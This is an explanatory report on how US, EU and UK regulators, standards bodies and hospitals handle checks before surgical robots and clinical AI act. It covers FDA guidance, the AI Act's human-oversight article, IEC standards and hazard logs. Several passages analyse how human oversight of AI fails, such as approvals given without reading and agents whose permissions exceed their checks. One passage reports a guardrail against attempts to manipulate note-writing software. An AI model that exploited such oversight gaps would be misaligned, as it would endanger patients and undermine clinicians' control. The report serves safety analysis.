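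Operating over a long-distance connection adds delay. In the earlier vessel example, the instrument travels 1 mm during the robot's own delay of 50 milliseconds. If the network adds another 200 milliseconds, the instrument travels 5 mm, and the surgeon sees a slightly outdated image. A gate that has to stop the arm quickly should therefore sit beside the patient, where it can still work if the connection fails. It also needs a fallback for when the surgeon is disconnected, which may last minutes, and a clinician at the bedside who can take over.

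The exclusions leave the robots that depend most on automatic gates with the least specific guidance. The draft would exclude the stroke robots that ARPA-H is funding, both because they are meant to be autonomous and because they work through catheters. It may also exclude robots that mill bone by themselves, since it describes RASDs as teleoperated, though a surgeon supervises the milling. All these machines still need the FDA's permission before sale, and the agency's general guidance on software applies to them. But each manufacturer has to work out with reviewers what evidence to provide for a gate.

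The FDA held a public workshop on autonomous and remotely operated robots on 2 and 3 December 2026. In its notice, *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), the FDA invited manufacturers, clinicians, patients and the public to share their experience with these devices. A workshop can't itself create a requirement, but the planned questions show what the FDA regarded as unsettled: terminology, the main technical considerations, the probable benefits and risks, and how future policy should treat technology that is still in development.

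Terminology could decide which rules apply to a product. Researchers already disagree by two levels about how autonomous an eye laser is. If the FDA asks for stronger evidence for "autonomous" robots in future guidance, manufacturers will have a strong incentive to describe their products as supervised. A definition based on whether a person can stop a wrong action in time would be harder to avoid than one based on whether a person is in the room.

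Readers of the notice will also see the term "Super Intelligence" (SI), which federal agencies now use in place of "artificial intelligence" under Executive Order 14434. Both terms appear on FDA pages during the change. "Super" here does not indicate how capable a device is, so an FDA page about SI-enabled devices may concern software that only measures a heart rhythm.

### Limits and fallbacks in other guidance

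The FDA's most direct advice about fallback concerns physiologic closed-loop control, in which a device measures something about the patient and adjusts treatment by itself. Examples include automatic ventilators and systems that control anaesthesia. In its final 2023 guidance, reported in Citeline's *Four More Guidance Documents Released*, the FDA recommends that manufacturers plan for bad or missing sensor data and provide a fallback mode for when automatic control can't safely continue.

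Stopping is usually a safe fallback for an opioid pump, but stopping a ventilator would suffocate a patient who can't breathe unaided. If a ventilator's oxygen sensor fails, the ventilator should therefore continue at fixed settings and sound an alarm. Those settings also need limits, because the last settings could already be wrong if the sensor gave false readings for ten minutes before it failed completely.

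In its 2023 guidance on software documentation, the FDA recommends fuller documentation if a software failure could create a probable risk of death or serious injury. Manufacturers should judge that risk before counting any controls, so a company can't submit less by arguing that its gate would catch the failure. This is sensible, because otherwise a company could use a gate that nobody had yet examined as a reason not to provide the evidence needed to examine it.

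Since 2014, the FDA has also recommended that manufacturers of infusion pumps submit an assurance case. Extending this recommendation to autonomous robots would help reviewers see which hazards a gate covers and which the surgeon must handle.

The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* replaced a version issued in June 2025. It covers design, labelling and the documents manufacturers should submit, and explains the FDA's approach to the security requirements Congress set for connected devices. Most important for a gate, the device should verify who sent a command and detect whether anyone has altered it. Neither check shows that the command is medically safe, because a surgeon with a valid login can still send an instrument into an artery.

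Software also changes after sale, and a small change can stop a gate from working. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA explained how a manufacturer can use a predetermined change control plan to get changes to AI software authorised in advance. The plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what results they must achieve. If a change fails its tests, the manufacturer should not release it. MedTech Dive reported in January 2025 that most AI devices on the market were "locked", meaning their models don't change after authorisation, and that the FDA was encouraging more companies to consider these plans.

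A company might want to loosen its gate's threshold because surgeons complain about false stops. A plan that requires only "no loss of overall accuracy" would allow this even if the gate began to miss more hazards, because safe commands far outnumber unsafe ones. The plan should set a separate limit on missed hazards and require new tests of the fallback.

### When does advice become a regulated action?

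Some software that helps clinicians make decisions isn't legally a medical device at all, and the FDA doesn't regulate it as one. Agler's slides summarise the four conditions:

1. The software does not acquire or process medical images or physiological signals.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for them.

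Software that fails any of these conditions is a device. For example, a program that suggests a dose of potassium could meet all four if it shows a doctor the latest blood result, the guideline and the calculation. If it submits the order itself, it would fail the third because it is no longer just recommending. If it gives only the dose, with no way to see how it was calculated, it would fail the fourth. Agler also gives time-critical software as an example of a device, which makes sense because a doctor with seconds to act can't review much.

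The FDA's final guidance of January 2026 keeps this distinction, according to *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a law-firm analysis republished by Mondaq. In effect, the law accepts human approval as the safety check for this kind of software. That is a reasonable way to decide where regulators spend their time, but a doctor who can review a recommendation may not do so. Doctors in the intensive care simulation let some unsafe doses through. The fourth condition ensures that doctors have the information, but not that they have the time or willingness to disagree.

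### The discussion paper on generative AI

Generative AI makes it harder to separate advice from action, because one program can answer a question, recommend a drug and then order it. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. The paper is neither guidance nor draft guidance. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the discussion paper sets no current expectations, even for the evidence that companies should submit.

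The paper proposes judging risk on two axes. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the first as what the device does, from giving information to acting autonomously, and the second as the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives a health risk score as a low-end example of the first axis. Prescribing a drug and starting an order set (a group of orders a hospital uses together for a common condition) are at the high end.

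The examples in this table are illustrative and do not come from the FDA.

| Activity | Limited consequences | Severe consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Reminds a patient that an eye test is due | Estimates the risk that a patient has sepsis |
| Directs | Recommends a moisturiser | Tells a patient to double an insulin dose |
| Acts | Renews an acne cream | Starts an opioid infusion |

The scheme rightly separates how much a device does from how much harm an error could cause. A robot that fetches blankets can be highly autonomous without needing a strict gate, while one wrong sentence about insulin could kill a patient. Two products on Agler's slides, neither described as generative, differ only slightly in how much they do. Both recognise surgical instruments on camera, but one marks on the screen where an instrument left the view, and the other, the Maestro, moves the camera.

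But the two axes account for reversibility and the time available to intervene only to the extent that these affect the consequences. Renewing the wrong 90-day supply of tablets and injecting the wrong drug could both count as severe, autonomous errors, even though a pharmacist has days to correct the renewal and there may be no time to correct the injection.

The scheme would also assign lower risk to a function that a clinician continuously supervises than to one acting alone, so a company could reduce its product's assessed risk by adding an approval button. The button makes patients safer only if the person pressing it catches errors. The FDA would do better to give credit for supervision only if the manufacturer has measured how well people catch errors when errors are about as rare as they would be in practice.

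Some outputs are hard to classify. The FDA asks whether advice to patients is inherently riskier than advice to professionals, and whether adding "talk to your doctor" makes a statement less directive. It also asks how to weigh a triage system that sends too many people to hospital against one that sends too few. A conversation can start with general information and end with an instruction, so the agency is considering tests of whole conversations.

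### Examining an AI system like a doctor

Nobody can test every question that a patient might ask a generative system. The FDA therefore suggests an assessment of competence, loosely modelled on how doctors train and qualify. It has two stages:

1. Benchmarking tests the device's clinical knowledge, safety behaviour, communication, and ability to cope with new situations, without involving patients.
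2. Clinical confirmation tests whether it works as intended in real or realistic conditions. The options run from past patient records to prospective studies. In between are actors playing patients and shadow deployment, in which the device runs alongside normal care but nobody acts on its output.

Shadow deployment is especially useful for testing a gate. A hospital could record every order the AI proposed and every order the gate would have stopped, then have doctors review both. This would measure the rate of false stops among the hospital's own patients before the system could harm any of them. It couldn't show what would have happened to the patients if the AI's orders had been carried out.

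The comparison with doctors has limits. An exam for people can sample a few topics because someone who understands kidney failure is unlikely to misread a simple potassium result. AI systems can have less predictable gaps. If 20 of the 1,000 cases in a benchmark test whether the device refuses a lethal order, a device could fail all 20 and still score 98%. The dangerous cases therefore need their own score and a much larger sample.

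The assessment also measures the model that proposes actions but not the gate that checks them. Comparing the system with and without the checks, as suggested earlier for agents that place orders, would cover both.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This could be a fair trade for an acne cream, because the early harms would be mild and a company could correct the software, but with an opioid infusion the first sign of a problem could be a death. Monitoring would also need counts of how often each device is used, which ECRI's planned work could help supply.

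### Agents and borrowed models

The paper treats AI agents, which carry out several steps towards a goal, as a separate topic, on which the FDA asks questions but proposes no rules. An agent is difficult to place on the two axes because what it does changes as it works. It might search a record, calculate a dose and submit an order within a few seconds. The first two steps only produce information, but the third acts on a patient. The cautious approach is to judge the whole agent by the most dangerous action it has permission to take, and to put the gate on that action. Removing that permission would move the agent down the scale more reliably than telling it to be careful.

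Many products also rely on a general-purpose model from another company. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that the model's developer may make changes that the device manufacturer didn't initiate. The FDA asks for views on a voluntary file in which developers could give the agency confidential information about their models. Filing wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, and the device manufacturer would still have to demonstrate safety. The manufacturer should have that responsibility, but it can only meet it if it learns about changes in time to repeat its tests. The problem is worse if the planner and the AI that checks it use the same model, because one update could introduce the same error into both.

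Comments on the paper closed on 19 October 2026. Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, told the health news outlet STAT that the agency aims to issue formal guidance, with a broad document on generative AI and narrower ones on particular topics. For now, the agency expects to apply its existing approach based on risk and intended use.

In 2026 the FDA gave breakthrough status to Cognita's and Aidoc's systems for drafting chest X-ray reports. That status speeds up development and review but isn't permission to sell. A radiologist reviews each draft, so both systems would rank well below full autonomy on the first axis. Their safety will depend heavily on whether radiologists notice a mistake stated confidently in an otherwise good report.

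The FDA's current position is uneven. Its scheme lists prescribing as an example of fully autonomous action, but in Utah the agency has left the checks on Doctronic's prescription renewals to the company and the state.

### What comes next

Each year, the FDA lists the device guidance it hopes to issue. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed surgical robots only among documents "under construction", and the draft followed in the last weeks of that fiscal year. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027, include guidance on both AI and surgical robots.

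Being on the list doesn't guarantee publication. The FDA divides its priorities into an A-list and a B-list, and works on the B-list as resources allow. MedTech Dive reported that the B-list for fiscal 2026 included final guidance on AI-enabled software and on the human factors information that companies submit. The human factors guidance could matter as much for gates as the AI guidance, since it could explain how a manufacturer should show that the person approving an action is able to refuse it.

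## What do European and British rules and the technical standards ask for?

In the European Union, a medical robot that uses AI has to comply with two laws. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) of 2017 covers the robot as a medical device, and the AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for its AI. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, so its medical device rules have to cover the AI as well. In both places, manufacturers get most of the engineering detail from technical standards.

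### How the two European laws fit together

Under the MDR, the maker of almost any device above the lowest risk class needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has appointed to assess products. Annex I requires manufacturers to reduce each risk first through safe design, then through protective measures such as alarms, and to rely on warnings and training only for the risk that remains. A manufacturer therefore can't rely on a warning about clipping the wrong duct if it could have built a working gate.

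The AI Act treats a robot's AI as high-risk if the AI is a medical device or a safety component of one, and the device needs a notified body's assessment. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component. The definition now covers any component whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people.

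An AI model that watches the surgical video and blocks cuts near an artery fits this definition, so both the gate and the controller it checks can be high-risk AI. AI that only adds convenience, such as software that files recordings after the operation, does not fit it. A gate made entirely of fixed rules, such as a speed limit, probably isn't an AI system under the Act, in which case the MDR governs it instead. That is reasonable, because engineers can test a fixed limit far more thoroughly than a trained model.

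The manufacturer goes through one assessment under the MDR's procedure that also covers the AI Act's requirements. Notified bodies for devices have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act. A body that can assess bone screws may not be able to assess a robot that has learned to suture, so the Omnibus gives separate codes to AI that learns from its environment and to emerging types of AI, including agents. Each body's designation then shows what it is competent to assess.

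A ward robot that only carries linen is machinery rather than a medical device. The Omnibus exempted machinery from the AI Act's main requirements and required the European Commission to add matching ones to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Two robots in the same hospital could therefore be subject to different laws, depending on whether the manufacturer gave them a medical purpose.

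### Human oversight, risk and robustness

Article 14 of the AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must suit the risks, the level of autonomy and the setting. Manufacturers can build oversight into the machine, specify measures for the hospital to take, or do both. The table lists what the person overseeing the AI must be able to do. Its last column applies each item to an imaginary robot that clips and cuts the ducts of a gallbladder.

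| The person must be able to | What this leaves open for the robot |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Whether anybody can see an anomaly before the clip closes |
| Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Whether awareness makes surgeons catch more errors |
| Interpret its output correctly | Whether the display shows enough anatomy to reveal a wrong choice |
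| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | What to do about a cut, which nobody can reverse |
| Intervene, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar | Which state is safe at each step |

These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a manufacturer may argue that some of them matter little for its product.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives the overseer information and the power to refuse, and Article 26 requires hospitals to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act sets no minimum time to react, but a strict notified body could still object, probably rightly, that oversight isn't effective if the instrument reaches an artery before the surgeon can press the stop button.

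Article 9 requires a risk management process that runs throughout the system's life. Manufacturers have to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as correct use, and such misuse surely includes a surgeon who, after many prompts, approves one without reading it. They must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds set beforehand. They can combine this with the risk management they already do for the device, usually under ISO 14971.

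Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in itself or its surroundings. Backup systems and fail-safe plans are among the permitted ways to achieve this, but neither is mandatory.

Manufacturers must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions, but Article 15 doesn't specify the metric. This omission is a weakness for gates, which need separate rates for missed hazards and false stops.

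### Which date applies to medical devices?

The high-risk rules apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028. Before the Omnibus, the date was 2 August 2027, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. The *AI Digital Health Newsletter* from the industry association MedTech Europe gives the old date as 2 August 2026, but that was the Act's general start date, and AI in regulated products already had an extra year. Lawmakers postponed the rules largely because the supporting standards and national assessment arrangements were late.

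Many robots won't have to comply even then. If a manufacturer has sold even one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. A robot launched in July 2028 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting Article 14. The exemption also discourages manufacturers from adding a better gate, because they may have to bring the whole AI system up to the new standard first.

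AI intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, however old it is. Much of Europe's surgery takes place in public hospitals, so how much surgical AI this deadline covers depends largely on whether those hospitals count as public authorities.

The AI Act duties due to apply in 2028 could still change. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where device law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act, and it may then limit the overlapping duties. Article 9, on risk management, is an obvious candidate because the MDR already requires it. Article 14, on human oversight, should be harder to set aside because the MDR has no comparable general duty.

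The other change is a reform of the MDR, which the Commission proposed in December 2025. It would make the device rules the primary framework for AI in medical devices, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The AI Act's requirements might then apply to robots only through device law, on that law's timetable. IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* describes European Parliament amendments of March 2026 that would similarly have moved regulated products out of the AI Act's direct requirements, but the final text did this only for machinery. Unless the MDR reform becomes law, manufacturers should plan for August 2028.

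### Britain's position in late 2026

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates AI with a medical purpose under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. In Great Britain, these rules are still based on older EU directives, while Northern Ireland follows the newer EU device regulations. A recent amendment for Great Britain strengthened the duty to monitor devices after sale. The British rules have no equivalent to the AI Act's article on human oversight.

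The MHRA runs trials with manufacturers to find out where the old rules fail, in a programme called the AI Airlock. The pilot accepted five of 40 applicants, and four of the five finished, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report*. The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven products, and the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) gives the results. All seven were software, so none moved an instrument or delivered a drug.

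The most relevant results come from TORTUS, which listens to consultations and writes clinical notes. Its makers studied when such software goes beyond writing notes and influences clinical decisions. About 39% of real-world notes contained output beyond the intended purpose without active guardrails, compared with 20% with them.

The team also tested two of the safeguards separately, first offline and then alongside real clinical work. The one that removes invented content worked in both settings. The one that blocks attempts to manipulate the software greatly reduced out-of-scope output offline but had no significant effect in real use, because real users weren't trying to manipulate it. A robot's gate could fail in the same way if its developers tested it only on faults they had inserted. It might stop every corrupted motor command in testing but be of little use in surgery, if no such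 commands occurred there and ordinary bleeding caused the serious errors.

TORTUS achieved a precision of 0.989 in real use, and experts at the workshops expected users to check such a reliable product less carefully over time. The MHRA concluded that human oversight may be inadequate as a "fixed" safety control, and that manufacturers should monitor whether it is still working. Review time and the amount of editing could serve as indirect signs. For a robot, the equivalent would be recording how long surgeons look at a plan before approving it. A steady fall from 40 seconds to two would deserve investigation, although a short look doesn't prove carelessness.

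The MHRA also set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which published 44 recommendations in September 2026. Its best-known proposal is staged authorisation, in which a new model would start under close supervision and strict limits, then gain fuller authorisation by performing safely in real use. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint to accelerate* (2026) compares this to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. The Commission also wants continuous monitoring, public access to safety information and stronger enforcement powers.

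Staged authorisation suits robots well, because it limits how many patients an undiscovered fault can affect. The hard part is deciding when a robot no longer needs supervision. A robot could complete 300 supervised operations without a serious failure and still have a true failure rate of 1 in 100. Supervisors would also need a way to stop a wrong action during the trial period, because otherwise they could only record the harm.

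Contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers should set out each side's risk controls, so that frontline staff don't carry "the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities", according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The Commission also found that many manufacturers declare their own AI products to be in the lowest risk class, which leaves regulators with little information about the dangers.

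Patient Safety Learning, citing the *Health Service Journal*, reports that a discussion paper for the Commission proposed setting regulation and risk controls according to an AI agent's level of autonomy. Autonomy alone would be a poor guide to danger. The commissioners' own advice was better, because they wanted agents to demonstrate their ability before taking on higher-risk work, much as junior professionals do.

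Robots that keep learning also need rules for changes after approval. *AI-embodied surgical robots can revolutionize surgery* reports an analysis by Granados, Dasgupta and colleagues at King's College London, and notes that regulators authorise a device in the form its maker submits, but these robots may keep changing afterwards. The US handles this with a change control plan agreed in advance. Britain hasn't yet made such plans a formal part of its rules, but the Commission's sixth recommendation would, according to Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*.

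On 6 October 2026 the government said it would take forward all 44 recommendations, and the MHRA opened applications for a third phase of the Airlock, according to the law firm Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). The MHRA's ten priorities for the following year include creating the conditions for safe deployment, with risk controls. But none of this changes the law immediately, according to Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026). A manufacturer applying in December 2026 still faces the old requirements.

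### The technical standards

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the main engineering standards for medical equipment. IEC 60601-1 is the general safety standard for medical electrical equipment, and several of the standards below add to it.

| Document | What it covers | What it contributes to a gate | What the manufacturer still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 80601-2-77 | Robots that place or move surgical instruments | Protection against hazardous movement, including after a single fault | Which anatomy to protect and how to recognise it |
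| IEC 80601-2-78 | Robots that move or support patients with impaired movement | Protection of a patient who is physically attached to the moving part | The safe range, speed and force for each patient |
| IEC TR 60601-4-1 | Medical electrical equipment with some autonomy | A way to describe who or what makes each decision | Whether to have a gate at all |
| IEC 60601-1-10 | Controllers that measure the patient and adjust treatment | Limits on the controller's output, and a fallback mode | The limits and the fallback |
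| IEC 62304 | Software in medical devices | Development and testing as rigorous as the risk requires | Which actions the software should check |

The single-fault principle is especially useful for robots. If one position sensor fails, the patient should still be acceptably safe, which is a strong reason to fit a second sensor and stop the robot when the two disagree. But a robot can also clip the wrong duct when every part is working, because its software has misinterpreted the anatomy. A second sensor on the joint would not detect that error, since the clip went where the software sent it.

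IEC TR 60601-4-1 is a technical report, so it offers guidance rather than requirements. Nagy and Haidegger trace its central term, "degree of autonomy", to a 1994 robotics vocabulary that did not define it properly. The technical report defined it more than 20 years later, using the four functions of generating, selecting, executing and monitoring an option. Designers can use these functions to decide where to place a gate, which belongs between selection and execution, and to find shared errors. For example, if the same model selects where to cut and monitors the result, misreading an image can cause errors in both functions.

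IEC 62304 sorts software into three safety classes, with the strictest for software that could contribute to death or serious injury. The class of software that controls a risk depends on that risk, so a gate that prevents fatal overdoses needs the most rigorous development even if it has only 50 lines of code.

However, since an amendment in 2015, manufacturers can count controls outside the software when they choose its class. These can include hardware, independent software and healthcare procedures, so a doctor's approval could in principle justify less rigorous development of the software that proposes the dose. Under the FDA's advice on documentation, by contrast, manufacturers should judge the risk before counting any controls. The IEC approach makes sense for a hardware interlock like the Therac-20's, but much less for an approval that a busy doctor may give without checking the dose.

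None of these standards is binding by itself. In the EU, a standard gains legal weight when the Commission lists it as harmonised in the Official Journal. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that standard covers. Designated standards have the same effect in Great Britain. A manufacturer may use another method if it shows that the result is as safe. Assessors often treat a current standard as evidence of what good practice requires, even if the standard has no formal status. A contract can also make a standard binding between a hospital and its supplier.

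The standards for the AI Act are still incomplete. The Omnibus requires the Commission to request new standards that would help manufacturers meet the AI Act and product laws together. If these define how to measure missed hazards and false stops, they could affect gates more than the Act itself does.

### Do any of these texts require a check before each action?

The AI Act explicitly requires human approval before an action in one case. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match from certain remote biometric identification systems until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The Act has no similar requirement for approval before a robot cuts a patient.

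The MDR comes closer for devices that deliver energy or drugs. They must have a means of "preventing or indicating" a dangerously wrong amount and, as far as possible, prevent the accidental release of dangerous levels. A hard limit on an infusion pump would satisfy the first duty, but so could an alarm, because the rule allows "indicating". Neither duty clearly covers applying the right amount of electric current to the wrong tissue.

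IEC 60601-1 has the most demanding wording on stopping. Where a machine relies on an emergency stop, the operator must be near enough and quick enough to prevent the harm, and the stop must not create a further hazard. If a robot can injure a patient in a tenth of a second, an operator can't press the button in time, so the manufacturer needs some other protection. This will often be an automatic gate, though a slower or softer instrument might also work.

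Apart from such cases, whether an action must be checked depends on the manufacturer's own risk analysis. There is a good argument for this freedom, since a bone mill needs a boundary, an insulin pump needs a prediction, and a law that prescribed either would soon be out of date. But a manufacturer who overlooks a hazard will also leave out the check for it, and a notified body has no list of actions that would help it notice the omission.

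Regulators could also require manufacturers to state, for each high-consequence action, what would stop the action if it were wrong, how long stopping it would take, and how often that safeguard fails in tests. They could do this without prescribing a design. From August 2028, Article 9 will give notified bodies grounds to ask for at least the failure rate, because it requires testing against thresholds that the manufacturer has set in advance.

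## What do hospitals expect before they let a robot or AI system act?

Hospitals decide whether to buy a device, who may use it and when to take it out of service. This means they can refuse a robot with weak pre-execution checks or add their own. Few binding rules specify how they should do this.

An imaginary US hospital wants a robot to mill bone for hip replacements, with AI software that proposes the cut. The table shows who could typically block the robot at each stage, though committees differ between hospitals.

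| Stage | Who can block it | A good reason to block it | Required or advised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | The equipment committee or the executive paying for it | The supplier can't say how often the boundary check fails | Advised |
| Risk assessment | Safety staff and clinical engineers | Nothing would detect a shifted registration | Advised |
| Local testing | Clinical engineers and the lead surgeon | The robot cuts outside the plan on a plastic bone | Advised |
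| Training | The head of the department | The team can't finish by hand after a stop | Mostly advised |
| Permission for each surgeon | The medical staff committee and the hospital's board | The surgeon has too little supervised experience | Required, but the hospital sets the criteria |
| Day of the operation | Anyone on the team | A landmark on the patient doesn't match the display | Depends on the accreditor and hospital policy |
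| After an incident | Hospital leaders, the manufacturer or the FDA | Nobody knows what caused the harm | Reporting serious harm is required, but pausing use usually isn't |

### Before the first patient

A hospital has most influence over a supplier before it signs the contract. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, published in September 2025, advises hospitals to ask how the supplier tested an AI tool for its intended use, how it evaluated bias, and whether it will validate the tool on a sample that resembles their own patients. For the hip robot, the hospital should add questions about missed hazards, false stops and access to the robot's logs. Without the logs, the hospital would struggle to investigate an accident, much as the Utrecht researchers struggled without the da Vinci's sensor data.

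Biz New Orleans' *BENZAIT Powers Nation's 1st Healthcare AI Certification* describes how one large health system reviews AI tools before buying them. Each tool needs an executive sponsor, a business case and a weighted risk assessment in 12 areas. AI agents that can act by themselves get a separate review. The account comes from BENZAIT, which helps run the process. A tool with an unacceptable hazard in one area can still get a good weighted score if it does well in the other 11, so a hospital also needs criteria that block a purchase whatever the total.

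Other hospitals adjust the review to the risk. Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI and data rules CIOs won’t leave behind in 2026* describes a quick review for trusted vendors and a comprehensive one for higher-risk tools. The hip robot should get the comprehensive review even if the hospital knows its manufacturer well, because a good record with scanners is weak evidence about a machine that cuts bone.

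Local testing shows whether the robot works with the hospital's own scanner, staff and network. Hospital staff could mill plastic bones, shift the registration by four millimetres to see whether anyone notices, and trigger a stop halfway through a cut. But even if they planted 30 errors and caught them all, the true miss rate could be about 10%. Local tests work well for finding a faulty installation, but the hospital has to rely on the manufacturer's larger tests for evidence about rare failures.

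### Permission to use the robot

A hospital grants each surgeon privileges, or permissions to perform particular procedures. Medicare, the US government's insurance programme for older and disabled people, requires participating hospitals to list each surgeon's privileges and base them on competence. It doesn't set a minimum number of robotic operations that a surgeon must have done.

Professional societies fill some of that gap with advice. The *Guidelines for Privileging for Robotic-Assisted Gynecologic Laparoscopy* from AAGL, a society of gynaecological surgeons, and the American Urological Association's standard operating practices for robotic surgery cover training, operations supervised by an experienced surgeon, and regular practice afterwards. A hospital can adopt these criteria, change them or write its own.

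The societies wrote this advice for robots that surgeons operate from a console, so it focuses on handling the instruments. A surgeon who supervises a milling robot needs different skills, above all spotting a wrong plan or registration and taking over after a stop. A hospital could test these skills by putting a wrong plan into a simulated operation and seeing whether the surgeon approves it. It should decide separately who may loosen the robot's limits, because being good at hip surgery doesn't qualify someone to reset a safety threshold.

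### On the day and after an incident

On the day of surgery, the team runs the robot's start-up test, checks landmarks on the patient and has the manual instruments ready. Anyone can object during the surgical time-out. Someone should also confirm that the software version is the one the hospital tested, since an update could have changed how the system checks actions before executing them.

A US hospital must tell the manufacturer within ten working days if a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, and must also report deaths to the FDA. These rules don't require the hospital to stop using the device. The clinic in Tyler put its Therac-25 back into service with the fault unexplained, and a second patient died. A hospital should therefore need approval from someone independent of the manufacturer before it returns a robot to use without knowing what caused the incident.

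Many incidents that could serve as useful warnings fall below the threshold for reporting. If a surgeon notices a bad registration just before the cut, nobody is hurt, but the same error could injure a patient at another hospital. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance advises hospitals to record AI near misses like other safety events and share them, without names, through an independent organisation. Because this is voluntary, the reports couldn't reliably show how often such events happen.

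### The Joint Commission's guidance and certification

The Joint Commission is the main accreditor of US hospitals, and the government relies on its accreditation when deciding which hospitals can take part in Medicare. The commission's AI guidance is not part of that accreditation, and the law firm Fenwick describes the guidance as non-binding in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*. The guidance covers governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, incident reporting, risk and bias, and training.

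In June 2026 the Joint Commission (2026) added a voluntary certification of how hospitals manage AI, which doesn't certify AI products themselves. The Coalition for Health AI published more detailed playbooks at about the same time. More than 100 healthcare organisations helped develop them, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*.

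In July 2026, Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey became the first health system to earn the Joint Commission's AI certification. Applicants must already have processes for responsible use, data protection, quality monitoring and voluntary incident reporting, and one part of the organisation must govern all its AI, according to TechTarget's *Inside Hackensack Meridian's first-in-nation Joint Commission AI certification*. BENZAIT's founder said the certification took three weeks, but the framework behind it had been in use for four years.

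The guidance's advice on monitoring works well for gates. It recommends that hospitals consider how close a tool is to decisions about patients and what could go wrong if it performs badly, then check the riskier tools more often. But it doesn't recommend measuring whether a person can stop a wrong action in time, or testing what a device does after a refusal, so a hospital could follow all of it and still use a robot with a dangerous fallback.

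### England's safety officers and hazard logs

In England, two NHS standards require clinical risk assessments for health IT. DCB0129 requires one from the manufacturer, and DCB0160 requires one from the organisation that uses the product. DCB0160 was expanded in 2018 to include medical devices, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018). The manufacturer can reuse one safety case for every customer, but each hospital has to assess its own installation.

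A clinical safety officer, who is a clinician with training in digital safety, runs the process. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* lists the officer's tasks, which include holding hazard workshops, judging whether the evidence shows that risks are under control, and reviewing the hazard log and the safety case report. For the hip robot, one entry in the log might look like this:

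| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| What could go wrong | The cutter removes healthy bone |
| Cause | The registration shifts after the surgeon approves it |
| Existing control | The boundary check, which can't detect this cause |
| Added control | The surgeon touches known landmarks before cutting and after every pause |
| Evidence | Tests on plastic bones with deliberate shifts |
| Person responsible | The lead hip surgeon |

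The third row is the most useful because it shows a cause that a working gate doesn't control. An officer who finds the evidence too weak can refuse to support the safety case, but the organisation is still responsible for meeting the standard.

NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health bodies must currently "have regard to" the two standards, which means taking them into account. This duty is weaker than a requirement to comply, although people often call the standards mandatory. A change in the law in July 2025 allows future versions to say "must comply", and another in February 2026 allows them to bind IT suppliers too. In practice, NHS buyers already routinely check that a manufacturer has met DCB0129, according to NHS guidance.

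A consultation on revising both standards closed in September 2026. In earlier focus groups, manufacturers and NHS staff wanted the requirements to stay mandatory but said the standards didn't cover AI properly and enforcement was too weak.

### How many hospitals test and monitor their tools?

Compliance data support the complaint about enforcement. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025. Among the 147 that gave enough data, the median organisation had safety cases under both standards for only 25.6% of its digital tools. Across all the tools with data, about 70% had no documented safety case at all.

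Those tools include ordinary software as well as AI, and a missing document doesn't prove that a tool is unsafe. The count of tools is also uncertain, since three hospital trusts reported using only three tools each. But a large hospital without a safety case for most of its software is unlikely to know which of its checks on clinical actions have been tested.

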